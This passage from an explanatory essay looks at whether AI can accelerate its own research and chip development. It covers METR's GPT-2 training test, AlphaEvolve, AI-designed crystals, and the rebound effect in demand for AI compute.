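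The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, and they cite a survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, or 2% to 4% per point. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for all training, instead of threefold, and research inputs still only triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the fourfold estimate. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, describes the calibration as a loose first draft and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation therefore doesn't show that acceleration has begun, but it is only weak evidence that acceleration won't begin.

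The gains may also come mostly from easy problems. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites several researchers who think AI agents have so far made only the easiest improvements. Programs can quickly check whether code runs faster, but testing a new architecture takes a large training run. If two parts of training each use half the compute, an agent that cut the compute for one of them to zero would only halve the total.

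METR looked for such limits in the contest to speed up GPT-2 training, which by then had made it 33 times as fast in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that people had to work roughly 16 hours for each further 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to do the same task, starting from a highly optimised version. AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

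*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between making AI cheaper to run and making it more capable. Cheaper AI provides more labour for the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI also reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. If those tasks are the bottleneck, more copies of the same system won't help much.

### AI in chip design and materials

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, then tests them and keeps the best. Google says AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit for one of its AI chips, and Whitfill and Wu cite Google's report that the system cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 1% saving equals about two days of growth.

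Google also uses AI to arrange the blocks of circuitry on its chips. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2023 that older methods did as well or better in their tests. Google replied that the researchers had left out an important training stage.

Google DeepMind predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals in 2023, but other chemists questioned how many were new or useful. Finding candidate materials is also a small part of the work, and chip researchers already have some, such as molybdenum disulfide, that they can't yet manufacture well. Even an AI that produced perfect ideas in 1985 would have shortened the next 34 years of EUV development only a little. AI could save more time by running factory equipment, spotting defects or simulating a light source, though machines would still take time to build and test.

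### Why a shortage can outlast the discovery

When a discovery makes something cheaper, people often use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. Suppose AI answers need a quarter as many chips as before. The total number of chips needed halves if customers buy twice as many answers, but doubles if they buy eight times as many. William Stanley Jevons described an increase like this in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

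AI looks like the second case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year. Yet token use has been growing about tenfold a year, and renting AI chips has become more expensive. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

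In January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, when investors wrongly expected demand for chips to fall after DeepSeek released a capable model with a low reported training cost. Spending on chips and data centres has kept rising since.

None of this proves that lower prices caused the growth, because models also got much better, and people would have used better models more even at the old price. Tokens are a poor measure of what customers receive, because reasoning models use many more tokens per answer. The fall in the price of reaching a fixed score also overstates how much customers save, since many switch to a newer, more expensive model instead of paying less for the same quality. A provider could get much better evidence by cutting the price of an unchanged model for randomly chosen customers and measuring how much more they use it.

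The rebound is easier to see in training, where developers have used better algorithms to build stronger models instead of buying fewer chips. Competition strengthens the rebound, because a company that only cut its spending would fall behind rivals that trained larger models. Genewein and colleagues expect the same in cybersecurity, where cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use far more of it.
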